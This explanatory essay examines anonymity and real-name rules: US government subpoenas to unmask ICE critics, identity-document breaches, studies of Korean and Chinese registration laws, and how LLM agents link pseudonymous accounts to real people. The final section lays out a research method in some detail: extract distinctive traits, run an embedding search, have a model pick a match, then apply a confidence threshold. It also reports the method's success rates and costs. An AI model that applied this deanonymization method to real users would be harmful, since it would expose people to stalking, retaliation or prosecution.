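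The organiser went to the ACLU, whose lawyers filed a motion to quash on 16 October. They argued that the customs law did not cover the request, and that naming the organisers would violate their rights to free speech and association. At a hearing in a federal court in California on 14 January 2026, a government lawyer, Sarah Balkissoon, said that DHS had the power to investigate threats or "impediments" to its officers. Two days later DHS withdrew the summonses.

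The organiser stayed anonymous, but only after finding free lawyers and waiting three months for a hearing. Because DHS withdrew its demand, the judge did not rule, and DHS remained free to send the same demand about somebody else. Steve Loney, one of the organiser's lawyers, thought this was why it withdrew. DHS had already done the same in California, where it wanted to identify the people behind six accounts that documented immigration raids. A magistrate ordered Meta in October 2025 not to hand over the information, and DHS withdrew in November. The ACLU of Northern California called that a victory for free speech, and it was one for the people behind those accounts.

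DHS subpoenas probably succeed more often than the public cases suggest, because those are mostly cases where a user got a warning and sued. EFF's list of known subpoenas, which it describes as a likely undercount, includes several that succeeded. Google gave ICE data on Amandla Thomas-Johnson, an international student who had attended a pro-Palestinian protest. PayPal and its payment app Venmo handed over data on a Minnesota racial justice organisation within two weeks. In April 2026, Google objected to a subpoena that covered the YouTube account of Georgia Fort, a Minnesota journalist. Nine days after that subpoena, DHS sent one about Fort to T-Mobile, which complied the same day. Fort's experience suggests that a person's protection depends on whichever company holding their records is most willing to comply.

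### The government's reason

DHS says it is protecting its officers. It told Military.com that it was investigating threats and doxxing (publishing someone's personal details without their consent). It also reported a 1,300% increase in assaults on its officers and an 8,000% increase in death threats (*DHS, ICE Sued Over Immigration Subpoenas to ID Social Media Users*, 2026). These percentages are hard to evaluate because DHS did not give the underlying numbers, but threats against the officers are certainly real.

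The argument for identifying speakers is strongest for accounts that post locations. A post that names a street can help a neighbour film an arrest, but it can also help someone attack an officer or escape. The Washington Examiner's *Antifa legal group and ACLU partner to protect militants* (2025) took this view of the people behind StopIce.net, an ICE-tracking site, and called them militants. In another case, an X user posted an address in a remark about donating to the ICE officer who shot Renee Good, a Minneapolis protester, in January 2026. The user's lawyer called the remark sarcastic and said the address was already circulating, but an investigator could still reasonably want to know who posted it.

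Officer safety does not explain all the cases. In October 2025, a man in Montgomery County read about a DHS lawyer who was trying to deport an Afghan asylum seeker. He found the lawyer's official address with a Google search and sent a short email urging "common sense and decency". Four hours later DHS subpoenaed Google for his data, and a few weeks later two agents and a police officer came to his home to question him. DHS withdrew the subpoena after he went to court.

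David Streever of Rochester, New York, sent ICE's acting director a much ruder email, comparing him to a Nazi and predicting that his conscience would torment him. NPR's *Judge blocks DHS from acting against a man over a harsh email* (2026) reports that agents tried to find Streever at his home, an airport and a hotel, and left a notice saying he might be breaking federal law. In September 2026 a judge found that the government had probably violated his right to free speech and temporarily barred it from carrying out its threats to prosecute him (Sundaram, 2026, *An ICE critic's email prompted a visit to the man's NY home*).

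### Grand jury subpoenas

By spring 2026 the government had started using a stronger tool, the grand jury subpoena. A grand jury is a panel of citizens that meets in secret to decide whether prosecutors have enough evidence to charge someone. Prosecutors can issue subpoenas in its name, usually without any juror asking for them. Bonnie Greenberg, a federal prosecutor for 37 years, told Bloomberg that a prosecutor only has to ask an assistant to type one up. A person who objects has to prove that the request is unreasonable or oppressive. Greenberg could remember only one person who had tried to do so, and that person lost.

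ICE first asked Reddit for details of the user who had sworn they imported nothing on 4 March 2026, and DHS withdrew the request on 27 March, after the user challenged it. On 31 March, Reddit received a grand jury subpoena, a much stronger tool, for much the same information over a period about three times as long. The most aggressive posts the user's lawyers found were a comment about where the officer who shot Good had lived, which added that he would hopefully move to a state prison, a suggestion for a protest sign, and a remark that the airport security agency "sucks". Prosecutors have not told the user what crime they are investigating.

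In June, Chief Judge James Boasberg refused to quash the subpoena or open the case to the public, according to the Civil Liberties Defense Center's *CLDC Responds to Federal Court Decision* (2026). Prosecutors may have shown him evidence that outsiders cannot see, so the decision does not prove that he approved an investigation of mere criticism. The user appealed. In October, civil liberties and trade groups filed a brief asking the appeals court to restrain such subpoenas, according to Trujillo's *Court Should Curb Abuse of Grand Jury Subpoenas Targeting Social Media Users* (2026).

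Four other users sued in November. They allege that prosecutors have sent at least 35 subpoenas to Bluesky, X and Meta under the name "Investigation 18", in bad faith and to gather intelligence on dissenters, according to the ACLU's *Lawsuit Alleges Sprawling Federal Grand Jury Investigation into Anonymous ICE Critics Online* (2026). One of them had posted "Burn ICE to the ground", which a prosecutor could want to investigate. Robinson (2026), in *Feds trying to unmask ICE critics with grand jury*, quoted an ICE spokesperson who denied suppressing speech and said the agency investigates "all credible threats". The government's reply is due on 14 December, and Boasberg will hear arguments on 6 January 2027, according to the Free Speech Center's *ACLU seeks court order blocking Trump administration's efforts to unmask ICE critics* (2026).

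### An email address is enough

None of these cases involved a real-name law. The companies had collected an email address, a phone number or connection records as part of normal business, and investigators can use any of these to find a name. The cypherpunk argument about records therefore applies to every stored identifier, including those no government asked for. Campaigning only against registration rules would not protect someone like the Montco organiser.

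Hughes's remedy of collecting less works where companies try it. The messaging app Signal stores so little that when American prosecutors demanded a user's data, it could supply only the times when the user created the account and last connected. But even Signal asks people to register with a phone number, and most companies have commercial reasons to collect much more. The state can also buy data from brokers instead of demanding it.

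The best-documented harms in the American cases are visits from agents, legal trouble and fear, rather than prison sentences. Hundreds of requests are also very few compared with the millions of people who have criticised ICE online, so the average critic runs a small risk. But that risk is unusually hard to manage, because some of those targeted had written nothing that a cautious person would think to delete. The number of requests probably depends less on the cost of a subpoena, which is close to nothing, than on the work of reading posts to decide whom to pursue, which AI greatly reduces.

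### Age checks

Legislators who want to protect children are giving companies better identifiers to store for all users, because a site can't keep children out without checking adults too.

In June 2025 the US Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that makes sites with a large share of pornography verify that visitors are adults, and about half the states had passed similar laws by then or soon after. *How and Why to Fight Back Against Social Media Bans* (Buckley, 2026) lists Massachusetts, Idaho, Minnesota and California among the states trying to keep young people off social media entirely. In Britain, sites that carry pornography or content encouraging suicide or self-harm have had to use "highly effective" age checks since July 2025. Australia has required the biggest social networks to keep out under-16s since December 2025, with fines of up to A$49.5 million. The European Commission has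 been testing an app with several member states that is meant to prove a user's age without revealing their name.

Not all of these laws demand identity documents. Texas bars the company that checks ages from keeping identifying information, and Australia bars platforms from making a government document the only option. Many services prefer to estimate age from a selfie, but the software makes mistakes, particularly with people close to the age limit. A 19-year-old mistaken for 15 will often need to show a document to get their account back.

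In October 2025, Discord announced that attackers had got into a support contractor's system and might have taken photos of identity documents belonging to about 70,000 users. Many of those users had sent in the documents to appeal a decision about their age. The attackers claimed to have far more, which Discord said was part of an attempt to extort money. A promise to delete documents after an age check would not have protected these users, because the copies were in the support system.

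Other services have lost documents in similar ways:

| Year | Service | Why it asked for identification | What leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Sign-in kiosks at clubs in New South Wales | Clubs must record their guests | A website claimed more than a million records, including licence scans |
| 2025 | Tea, an app where women warn each other about men | To keep men out | About 13,000 selfies and identity photos, among 72,000 images |
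| 2025 | Discord | To settle appeals about age | Identity photos of about 70,000 users |

The club records resemble the log of bar visits that May predicted in 1997. Tea said it had kept its old images to meet law enforcement requirements about cyberbullying, which were meant to protect people but helped to expose them. Users of the message board 4chan then shared the women's photos. The 2011 breach in South Korea was much larger, affecting about 35 million accounts while the real-name rule was in force.

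Most of the thieves in these cases wanted money or entertainment and were not targeting critics. But once a record leaks, the limits on who may see it no longer work, because the new holders never agreed to them. People also usually cannot change the leaked details, such as a face or a date of birth, the way they can quickly replace a stolen password.

### When unmasking is justified

Police sometimes have good reasons to want names, such as when they need to quickly find an adult who is grooming a child online. In the first half of 2025, governments and police forces made 1,179 requests to Reddit, more than in any earlier reporting period, and the largest share concerned child safety. Reddit disclosed data in 82% of cases. If platforms had kept no user data, as a strict cypherpunk would like, many of those investigations would have stopped there, as would many investigations of death threats.

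Defamation and hate speech are more difficult, because people disagree about which statements are unlawful. In July 2026, the premier of the Australian state of Victoria, Jacinta Allan, proposed letting a tribunal order social media and AI platforms to identify anonymous users accused of vilification. Stan (2026), in *Victoria proposes forcing social media platforms to unmask anonymous accounts*, reported that Victoria would be the first Australian state to do this. The proposal addresses a real problem, because people who face a campaign of racial abuse have a right to complain but often can't identify their abusers. But if the tribunal orders a platform to name an accused user before it has looked at the evidence, people could file complaints just to identify someone they had argued with online.

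American courts give anonymous speakers reasonable protection against being identified through private lawsuits. In *Dendrite v. Doe*, a 2001 case about anonymous posts on a message board, a New Jersey court required the company suing to try to notify the posters, quote the exact statements it objected to, and provide evidence for every part of its claim. The court then weighed the strength of the case against the right to speak anonymously. Other courts apply versions of this test, and it can protect speakers. Gizmodo reported that a magistrate refused to make Reddit identify users who had discussed downloading pirated films, because the film producers seeking their names had not shown a need that outweighed the users' rights. In another case, EFF defended a lifelong Jehovah's Witness who had criticised the organisation on Reddit, and the court refused to let the organisation's publishing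 arm use a copyright claim to learn the critic's name.

In those cases the name stayed hidden until somebody persuaded a judge to order it revealed, whereas under an administrative subpoena the name comes out unless somebody objects in time. With a grand jury subpoena the user may get a hearing, but has to argue against an investigation whose subject the prosecutors won't disclose. So an American who posts anonymously is currently better protected against a film company than against the government, although the government can do a critic much more harm.

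Judicial review could address much of the cypherpunk worry if it took place before companies handed over identity records. In February 2026 EFF and the ACLU of Northern California asked ten technology companies to insist on a court order before complying with a DHS subpoena, and to give users as much notice as possible. Notice matters as much as the order, since a judge who hears only the government's side is easier to convince. An appeals court helped somewhat in a 2025 case about X, described in *DC Circuit Strikes Down Social Media Subpoena Gag Order*, by holding that the government could not decide for itself which subpoenas to keep secret from users, because the law gives that decision to a judge. Emergencies such as a child's kidnapping would still require an exception, with a judge reviewing the request afterwards.

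Such a rule would not stop thieves, and it would do little in a country whose courts obey the police ministry. It also depends on companies that have little stake in the outcome. The ACLU of the District of Columbia (2026) represents a Canadian, living in Canada, who used a pseudonym to criticise federal agents' killings of Renee Good and Alex Pretti in Minneapolis. DHS then demanded all records relating to his Google accounts, again under the customs law. Google had not complied when he sued in May, but according to his complaint it had made clear that it "cannot promise to hold out forever".

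## What real-name rules do to what people say

Supporters and opponents of real-name rules mostly agree that people write more carefully when somebody can identify them. Supporters expect that care to remove insults, false rumours and threats. Cypherpunks expect it to remove lawful speech too, which is the chilling effect that Chaum warned about. If a forum gets fewer posts after a new rule, the missing posts may be abuse, lawful criticism such as complaints about the mayor, or some of each.

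Abuse is easier to measure than self-censorship, because a program can search posts for swear words. Researchers can't read posts that people decided not to write, so they look for indirect signs, such as which users stopped posting, what those users used to write about, and whether criticism fell more than praise. A study that finds no chilling effect may have been unable to detect one.

### South Korea's rule

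South Korea first tied names to posts on election websites in 2004. *Real Names and Responsible Speech*, a history of such rules, attributes this to incumbent politicians' worry that unregulated comments might affect election results. In 2005 a woman refused to clean up after her dog on the subway, a witness posted photographs, and within days strangers had published her identity and details of her past. Several celebrities also killed themselves, and many people blamed malicious comments. The subway case was a weak argument for real names, since the woman was harmed by having her identity exposed. But cases like it started the debate that led parliament to extend the rule to ordinary websites in 2007.

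The Constitutional Court of Korea's 2012 decision, *Confirmation of unconstitutionality of Article 44-5*, describes how the country's real-name system worked. At first the rule covered portals and sites for user-made content with at least 300,000 users a day, and news sites with at least 200,000. From January 2009 it covered any site with more than 100,000 users a day, which raised the number of covered sites from 37 to 153. Blogs, members-only sites and social networks were exempt because the regulator, the Korea Communications Commission, regarded them as private. A site that ignored an order to comply faced a fine of up to 30 million won, about $26,000.

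Sites could check identity by fax or in person, but most relied on credit-rating companies. The user typed in a name and resident registration number (a national identity number), or mobile phone or credit card details, and the company checked them. The user could then post under a nickname. The site had to keep the identity information until six months after the post came down, or indefinitely if the post stayed up.

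Cho and Kim (2012), in *Empirical Analysis of Online Anonymity and User Behaviors*, noted that most large Korean websites already verified identity at sign-up, so existing members did not have to do anything new when the real-name law took effect in July 2007. For them, the law mainly brought a legal duty on the site and a lot of publicity. Any effect on their behaviour would therefore come from being reminded that someone could trace them.

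### Did Koreans become more polite?

The regulator's own study found that malicious comments made up 13.9% of messages on internet forums in 2007, and that the share fell by only 0.9 percentage points in 2008, a drop of about one-fifteenth. The figures come from a *Korea IT Times* article quoted in *Internet "Real Name" Law Violates the Constitution* (Global Voices, 2012). The comparison is crude, because the rule was already in force for the second half of 2007 and nobody knows what the share would have been without it. Still, the rule's supporters had hoped for a much larger drop.

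Cho and Kim used a better comparison. They collected about two million posts from a large portal's political board, where people used nicknames, and fewer from a newspaper's forum that already showed real names before the law. They counted posts containing any of 34 swear words, and did the same for the previous year to allow for seasonal changes.

| Share of posts with swear words | 60 days before the rule | 60 days after | Same two periods in 2006 |
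|---|---|---|---|
| Portal board with nicknames | 5.16% | 3.71% | 5.95%, then 6.68% |
| Newspaper forum with real names | 4.66% | 4.71% | 6.88%, then 5.17% |

Swearing on the nickname board fell by more than a quarter, although it had risen over the same months in 2006. It hardly changed on the newspaper forum, where the law revealed little new about posters. This is the best evidence that registration alone can make people more polite, but it comes from only two forums, and people can be vicious without using a listed swear word. Cho and Kim's results also conflict on who changed. Their totals suggest that the most frequent posters cleaned up their language, while their analysis of individuals suggests that occasional posters did and frequent ones got worse.

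They found little lasting effect on participation. Daily posts on the nickname board fell from 462 to 388 in the first three weeks, but over six months posting rose far above its earlier level, probably because of political events. Some people may have stopped posting permanently, since those who had posted only once in the month before the law were less likely to post again than similar users a year earlier.

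Other Korean studies offer less support for the rule. Woo, Nah and Choi (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Effect of the Real-Name System*, found that posts and replies on a well-known community portal both decreased after the law, while deletions increased. Slander and swearing did not decline in posts, and declined in replies only when the original post was already abusive. The rule seems to have discouraged people from joining abusive exchanges more than from starting them. Cho and Kim criticised the study for covering only ten days on each side of the change. This objection is fair, particularly because posting on the board they studied dipped and then recovered.

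Lyou (2013), in *The Implementation and Effects of Real Name Verification Policy on Internet*, counted comments on Daum, another big portal. The number dropped clearly at first and seems to have kept declining. Lyou thought this might be a chilling effect, and may be right, but the count doesn't show whether the missing comments were lawful, and Koreans were also moving to social networks in those years.

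By the general election of April 2012, the regulator had announced that the rule would end, and some news sites had already stopped checking names. Cho and Kwon (2015), in *The impacts of identity verification and disclosure of social cues on flaming*, compared 13,219 political comments on 26 news sites during the campaign. Surprisingly, 18.1% of comments on sites that still verified identity contained swearing or name-calling, compared with 11.5% on sites that did not.

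There isn't enough evidence to conclude that checking people's identity makes them rude. The sites chose whether to keep checking, only five did, and a small group of heavy commenters wrote almost half the comments on those five. A tedious check may put off casual readers with something mild to say and leave the people who are angry enough to bother. Overall, the Korean evidence suggests that registration reduced abuse modestly at best, and less reliably than its supporters claimed.

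### The breach and the court's ruling

In July 2011, hackers stole the data of about 35 million users of the portal Nate and the social network Cyworld, more than half of South Korea's population. The data included names, phone numbers, email addresses, passwords and national identity numbers, according to AP's *Alleged hacking attack hits Internet users* (2011). The company running the sites had reportedly encrypted some of the more sensitive information, according to Inside Privacy's *South Korea plans to end requirements for Internet users*.

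The real-name law deserves only part of the blame critics gave it, because the big sites were collecting identity numbers before the law required it, and thieves might well have found the same files without it. But the law did oblige sites to keep such information, so a cautious company could not choose to delete it. The theft also damaged the system itself, because credit companies checked for a matching name and number, and anyone with the stolen list could try to pass as one of 35 million other people. In December 2011 the regulator said it would review the rule and phase out the online collection of resident registration numbers, as The Korea Times reported in *Korea to overhaul controversial online identification law* (2011).

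The Constitutional Court struck the rule down first, on 23 August 2012. Three people who had been unable to comment anonymously on YouTube's Korean site and two news sites had challenged it in January 2010, and the online newspaper *Media Today* filed another challenge that April. *SKorean court ends law requiring real names online* (Youkyung Lee, 2012) reported that all eight judges agreed.

The judges accepted that the government was entitled to fight defamation and that the threat of identification was a reasonable way to do it, but they thought less harmful methods were available. Police could often trace offenders through network addresses, and websites could take down illegal posts. A determined offender could also evade the rule by entering someone else's name and number. The rule covered everyone who posted on a major site, whatever they wrote, and so treated citizens "as if they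 are all potential wrongdoers".

The judges then weighed the law's benefits against its harms. The regulator's own research showed no significant fall in defamatory posts. Users were leaving for foreign sites, where Korean law was hard to enforce. YouTube had switched off uploads and comments for users in South Korea in 2009 to avoid verifying them, and they got around this by changing their country setting. As for the harms, the court thought it highly probable that people who were unsure what the law prohibited would not post at all. Foreigners and overseas Koreans without a registration number could not post.

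The court predicted that the rule would silence people, but its judgment gives no figures to support this. The prediction was still reasonable. Online libel could bring up to three years in prison, and until 2010 people could also face criminal punishment for posting false information. Open Net's *Internet identity verification rule struck down in 2012* (2023), by an expert witness who testified against the rule, claims that investigators obtained the identities behind several million web pages a year without a warrant or notice to the writers. If that is roughly right, cautious Koreans had good reason to hesitate before criticising a politician.

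The court has since applied the same reasoning unevenly. In *Case on Real-Name Verification on Internet During Periods of Election Campaigns* (2021), it struck down the older rule for news sites at election time. But in *Case on Identity Verification System on Message Boards of Public Institutions* (2022), it upheld identity checks on message boards run by public bodies, by a vote of five to four according to Choi's *Constitutional Court Rules 5:4 Constitutional Validity of Real-Name System*. People turned away from a ministry's board can still complain elsewhere, so checks on public bodies' boards are much less harmful than a check on every large forum.

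### Who went quiet on Weibo

Researchers have looked hardest for signs that real-name rules stop people from speaking on Weibo, a Chinese microblogging service. From 16 March 2012, anyone who wanted to post there had to give an identity number or something linked to one, such as a mobile number. Users could still post under a nickname, and people who did not register could still read posts.

Fu, Chan and Chau (2013), in *Assessing Censorship on Microblogs in China*, collected 111 million posts from the first half of that year. The posts came from about 350,000 accounts with at least 1,000 followers, a threshold that kept out most spam. To study registration, they compared the 99 days before the rule with the 99 days after it. Total posting fell for about a month and then recovered, and the drop was too small to distinguish from ordinary variation.

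Fu and colleagues then looked at individual users. Of the 166,725 who posted at least once in the first period, 57,155 (34.3%) posted nothing in the second. They calculated which characteristics were associated with falling silent and expressed the results as odds ratios. A group's odds are the number who went silent divided by the number who did not, so an odds ratio of 2 means one group's odds were double another's.

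Location had the largest odds ratio. The odds of going silent were 2.12 times as high for users who said they lived in mainland China as for users who gave Hong Kong, Taiwan, Macau or another place outside the rule. The ratio was about 1.7 both for users without Weibo's verified status and for users who let anyone comment on their posts. It was only 1.05 for women compared with men.

The researchers also matched 3,000 silent users from the four places that had officially trialled the rule with similar users who kept posting. Before the rule, the silent users had used the phrase "two meetings", the annual political gatherings in Beijing, 5.7 times as often as the matched users. The ratio was 5.5 for Syria and 4.9 for Wang Lijun, a central figure in that year's biggest political scandal. Fu and colleagues suspected that the rule had selectively silenced people who wrote about politics and were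 probably ordinary citizens with smaller followings.

This is suggestive, but it does not show that the rule caused the silence. A third of users went quiet, but the study has no figure for how many would normally stop over three months. The comparison with Hong Kong partly addresses this, since users there also get bored and leave. But mainland users had other reasons to stop. On 15 March, the day before the rule began, the Communist Party removed Bo Xilai, the leader at the centre of the scandal, and the researchers expected this to bring more censorship. Some of the silent users may have lost their accounts, and the scandal, rather than registration, may have frightened others.

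The top terms in the word list include Women's Day, White Day (a romantic holiday on 14 March), and Lei Feng, a model soldier whom China commemorates on 5 March. The two meetings also take place in early March. The silent users may therefore have differed from the others partly in when they posted, rather than in how political they were. Fu and colleagues also could not rule out that people had opened new accounts, and they called their findings preliminary.

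Interviews give a less dramatic picture of life under the rule. For *Managing the micro-self*, Jiang (2015) spoke to 22 Weibo users and editors in 2012 and 2013 and rejected the idea that users either obeyed or resisted. Jiang also stressed that the companies mediated between the state and users and helped negotiate how the policy worked.

### Investors under their own names

The strongest evidence in favour of registration comes from investment forums. China's two most popular ones started verifying users at different times after the Cybersecurity Law took effect in 2017. *User Anonymity and Information Quality of Social Media*, which Tianyu Zhang presented at the University of Hong Kong, uses that gap for a difference-in-differences comparison. It takes the change in information quality on the forum that had started verifying users and subtracts the change on the forum that had not. This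 should cancel out anything that affected both forums, such as a falling stock market.

Information quality rose significantly on the forum that verified its users. The improvement came from people who stayed, mainly very active users, who became more careful about what they posted. In another version of the study, the researchers looked for self-censorship that lowered quality among other users and found no evidence of it.

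This result counts against the cypherpunks because it shows that caution can be good for readers. Someone who posts twenty stock tips a day may well do better to post five and check them first. But the study tests only for self-censorship that makes information worse. A forum could lose an employee's true warning about a factory while its remaining posts became more accurate on average, and quality per post would not reveal the loss.

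Gao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *The Value of Social Media Anonymity*, reached almost the opposite conclusion about an earlier Chinese rule. In February 2015 the government ordered internet services to verify their users from 1 March. The researchers studied Guba, a site with a message board for each listed Chinese company, and compared companies that people had discussed a lot before the rule with those they had discussed little. After the rule, posts became fewer, shorter and less original, and contained fewer numbers. Negative posts fell more than positive ones, and posts on Guba became less useful for predicting disappointing profits.

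Gao and colleagues also found that the market value of the most discussed companies fell relative to the value of their assets. A company with one standard deviation more prior discussion lost about 5%, or 667 million yuan on average. That seems a large loss to attribute to a message board. Chinese shares rose steeply and then crashed in mid-2015, and the shares most popular with small investors were probably the most exposed. The researchers tested for earlier overvaluation and concluded that it did not explain their result, but their finding about negative posts is more convincing than their finding about market value.

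The two studies also rest on conflicting assumptions about when services began verifying users. Gao and colleagues assume that the 2015 rule bound every Chinese service, so that nobody could move to an anonymous one. Zhang's comparison requires one leading investment forum to have started verifying users later than the other, after the 2017 law. If Zhang is right, the 2015 rule was less universal than Gao and colleagues assume, and their estimates mix the effect of registration with that of a general tightening. The two studies' results could still be compatible, because registration might improve the average post while removing some of the bad news that investors most need.

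Investors had reason to fear posting bad news. In 2017 a doctor, Tan Qindong, posted an article questioning whether a well-known medicinal liquor was toxic. The manufacturer sued, and in January 2018 police used Tan's real-name registration to arrest him for damaging a company's reputation. He spent more than three months in detention, and the company dropped its complaint after his wife apologised.

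Better conduct was also short-lived on three other forums, all Chinese. *The Impact of Anonymity* (Li and Hui, 2019) looked for pirated material in more than 1.9 million of their posts from around the time of a 2017 change that required users to link their accounts to their identities. Piracy fell very briefly after the change but increased in the long run. Perhaps users were careful until they noticed that nobody was pursuing them for piracy.

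### When readers can see who is speaking

Display rules are supposed to work because most people care what friends and colleagues think of them. Cho and Kwon found some support for this on Korean news sites, which also let people comment through a social media account that showed readers a profile picture and a link to the commenter's page. Of those comments, 10.7% were abusive, compared with 17.0% of comments from ordinary accounts. However, commenters chose how to log in, and someone planning to insult a candidate would have reason to avoid an account that showed their photograph.

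Rost, Stahel and Frey (2016), in *Digital Social Norm Enforcement*, found the opposite in more than 500,000 comments on a German petition site. Commenters who gave their names were more aggressive than those who did not. The researchers' explanation is that people who attack a politician or company in a petition think they are defending a shared standard and want others to see them do it. Here too, people chose whether to give their names, so the finding describes the kind of person who signs an angry comment and may not predict the effect of a compulsory rule.

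The American news site Huffington Post changed its identity rules for all commenters twice. At first, people could easily create new accounts. From late 2013 they had to authenticate their accounts through Facebook but could still show readers a pseudonym, and in 2014 the site moved its comments to Facebook, where people appeared under their profile names. Moore, Fredheim and colleagues (2021), in *Deliberation and Identity Rules*, measured how complex the reasoning was in tens of millions of comments. Reasoning became more complex when lasting pseudonyms replaced throwaway accounts, then less complex when real names replaced the pseudonyms, although it remained more complex than at the start. Complexity is not the same as politeness, and many readers probably left or arrived when the system changed. But if real names were what improved discussion, comments should have been best in the last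 stage.

A change at Naver, South Korea's largest portal, provides similar evidence. Since March 2020, a reader who clicks on a commenter can see the person's nickname, part of their user ID, their recent comments, and how many they have deleted. *Effects of Comment History Disclosure on Portal News Comments* (Lee and Bang, 2021) compared Naver with its rival Daum, which had shown such histories since 2015, using 12,726 comments on business news from the three months before and after the change. Naver's comments became more positive and about two-thirds of a word longer, on an average of twelve words, but their quality did not improve.

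These effects are small, and business news is calmer than politics. Still, they suggest that a visible comment history can provide some of the benefits people expect from real names, as Finney predicted when he argued that reputation could replace identity. It also makes a person's comments easier to link, since anyone trying to identify a commenter can now read all their recent comments in one place.

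### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement is about who learns the name. A Korean who insulted an actor under a nickname in 2008 was still anonymous to the actor's fans and could reasonably expect that the police would not pursue one insult among thousands, so registration gave that person little reason to be polite. A visible profile affects people who care about their readers' approval, but it can encourage abuse when those readers side with the abuser.

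The effect of caution also depends on the topic. A careful investor checks a figure before posting it, which benefits other investors, but a careful critic of the government may avoid the subject altogether, because checking the facts does not make the criticism safer. Bad news about a company is useful to investors but can anger a powerful firm, which may be why Gao and colleagues found the largest losses among negative posts.

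How much a real-name rule silences people probably depends most on the threat of punishment and on whether they can go elsewhere. Koreans who disliked the rule could move to Twitter or YouTube, so a fall in comments on Daum overstates how much less they said. Chinese users could not easily do the same, since the government blocks most of the alternatives. They had also seen officials detain people over posts, so they had much more reason to fear a record linking their nickname to their real name.

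The third premise of the cypherpunk argument therefore holds best where a government or powerful company punishes lawful criticism, and less well where the main risk is looking foolish. The rival claim, that real names improve conduct, is weaker than its popularity suggests. Registration improved conduct only slightly or temporarily, and lasting pseudonyms did at least as well as real names where researchers could compare them.

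These studies all cover years when people had to choose which posts to read. Weibo's operator reportedly employed a thousand people to monitor posts in 2012, when the service claimed more than 300 million accounts, so most users could assume that no official would notice an ordinary complaint. People who expect software to read everything they write have less reason to assume this, and may hold back more than Weibo's users did in 2012.

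## How AI links pseudonyms to people

Software that reads every post is a much bigger threat to a writer if it can also identify the writer. The cypherpunks' fourth premise was that pseudonyms and cryptography would prevent this, but neither changes the content of the posts. Someone who mentions their job, their town and an unusual hobby over several years has published most of what a stranger needs to identify them, and AI now makes the search easy.

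### Why pseudonyms used to work

Pseudonyms mostly relied on practical obscurity. Deanonymization, or finding the person behind an anonymous or pseudonymous record, was often possible, but somebody had to read the posts, notice which details mattered and look for a person who matched them. Most people were not worth that effort, and Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) note in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* that skilled investigators reserved it for high-value targets.

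Computers could do the matching much faster, but only when the data was already in tables. Netflix published customers' film ratings, without names, for a programming contest. In 2008 Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov showed that they could match customers in this data to public profiles on the film site IMDb using only a handful of ratings. Their method gave extra weight to rarely rated films, because two records that share an obscure documentary are more likely to belong to the same person than two that share a blockbuster. It made a guess only when one candidate clearly stood out.

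According to *Reproduction and Replication of an Adversarial Stylometry Experiment* (Wang, Juola and Riddell, 2026), researchers in 2012 could pick the right author of a text out of 100,000 candidates 20% of the time. Programs that do this count small habits, such as how often a writer uses "the" or "or". This was far better than a random guess, which would be right once in 100,000 tries, but the programs still named the wrong person four times out of five. They also needed a few thousand words by each candidate, which somebody had to collect.

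### From a profile to a name

Lermen and colleagues tested whether large language models, the AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, could do an investigator's work of identifying people behind pseudonyms. They found 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, so the researchers knew these users' identities. They had a model summarise each user's posts, and removed names, web addresses and anything else that directly identified the person. They then asked an AI agent with web search to identify the user from the summary.

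Of 338 targets, the agent identified 226 correctly and 25 incorrectly, and made no guess for the other 87. Its precision, the share of its guesses that were right, was 90% (226 of 251). Its recall, the share of all targets it correctly identified, was 67% (226 of 338). An attacker who guesses only when very sure will have high precision and low recall.

Each attempt cost between $1 and $4, so trying 10,000 accounts would cost $10,000 to $40,000, less than an investigator's annual salary.

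The agent did worse on Reddit. It identified 13 of 25 academics, with 72% precision, and 9 of 36 people who had asked for career advice, with 90% precision. The researchers think the career group was harder because many people in it wrote about software jobs in general terms, without mentioning an employer or project that set them apart.

When an AI can search the web, it is hard to separate its contribution from the search engine's. Lermen and colleagues therefore also built a four-step method that uses a fixed list of candidates.

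A model first reads a person's posts and lists the details that are distinctive and unlikely to change. The paper gives an invented example of a children's nurse in Nelson, British Columbia, who keeps ball pythons, brews mead and plays roller derby. Thousands of people share each of those details, but probably only one person has them all.

Software then turns each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and retrieves the candidates whose embeddings are closest to the target's. This search is fast enough to run on tens of thousands of people, but the closest candidate is often the wrong person.

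Next, a language model compares the target with the 100 closest candidates and picks one or none, and a stronger model checks the pick. Finally, the attacker sets a confidence threshold and discards any match that the model rates below it. Raising the threshold increases precision and lowers recall.

Lermen and colleagues used AI to search for the owners of 987 LinkedIn profiles among about 89,000 Hacker News users. A stalker or an employer who knows a person's name and wants to find out what they post would have the same task. At 99% precision, the method found 45.1% of the accounts, compared with 0.1% for a version of the Netflix attack.

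That comparison favors the AI, because Narayanan and Shmatikov designed their method for film ratings, and here it used a list of 332 attributes such as employers and programming languages. The embedding search alone found 4.4%, so most of the gain came from the reasoning step. The 45.1% figure is also less reliable than it looks, because it depends on where four or five wrong guesses happened to fall. A separate analysis in the same paper, also with 89,000 candidates, gives 33.0% at the same precision.

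The researchers admit that their targets were easier than most. People who link to their LinkedIn page from a forum are not trying to hide and probably reveal more about themselves than people who are, even after a program has removed their names. To get around this, the researchers also split individual Reddit users' histories into two halves a year apart and tried to match them, succeeding for 38.4% at 99% precision from a pool of 10,000. But two halves of one account resemble each other more than somebody's main account resembles their secret one.

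Both biases make recall look too high for ordinary pseudonymous accounts. But the models in these tests date from late 2025, and newer ones are considerably better.

### When most people have no match

Every target in the LinkedIn test had a Hacker News account to find. Most people on LinkedIn do not post on Hacker News, so the 99% precision measured in the test may not hold in practice.

If every profile has a match, 45.1% recall at 99% precision means 451 right names and about 4.6 wrong ones per 1,000 profiles. If instead only 1,000 of 100,000 profiles have a match, and wrong guesses come at the same rate per profile, the attack still finds 451 people but also makes about 456 wrong guesses.

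| | Every profile has a match | One profile in 100 has a match |
|---|---|---|
| Profiles checked | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Right guesses | 451 | 451 |
| Wrong guesses | About 5 | About 456 |
| Precision | 99% | About 50% |

Lermen and colleagues give a general formula for this:

precision = πR / (πR + πW + (1 − π)F)

Here π is the share of profiles that have a match, R is recall, W is the share of profiles with a match for which the attack picks the wrong one, and F is the share of profiles without a match for which it picks anyone. When π is close to zero, the share of the attack's picks that are correct depends mostly on F.

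The example sets F equal to W, which probably favors the attacker. A person's real account usually ranks above the lookalikes if it is among the candidates. If it is absent, a lookalike always ranks first, and only the confidence threshold can prevent a false match.

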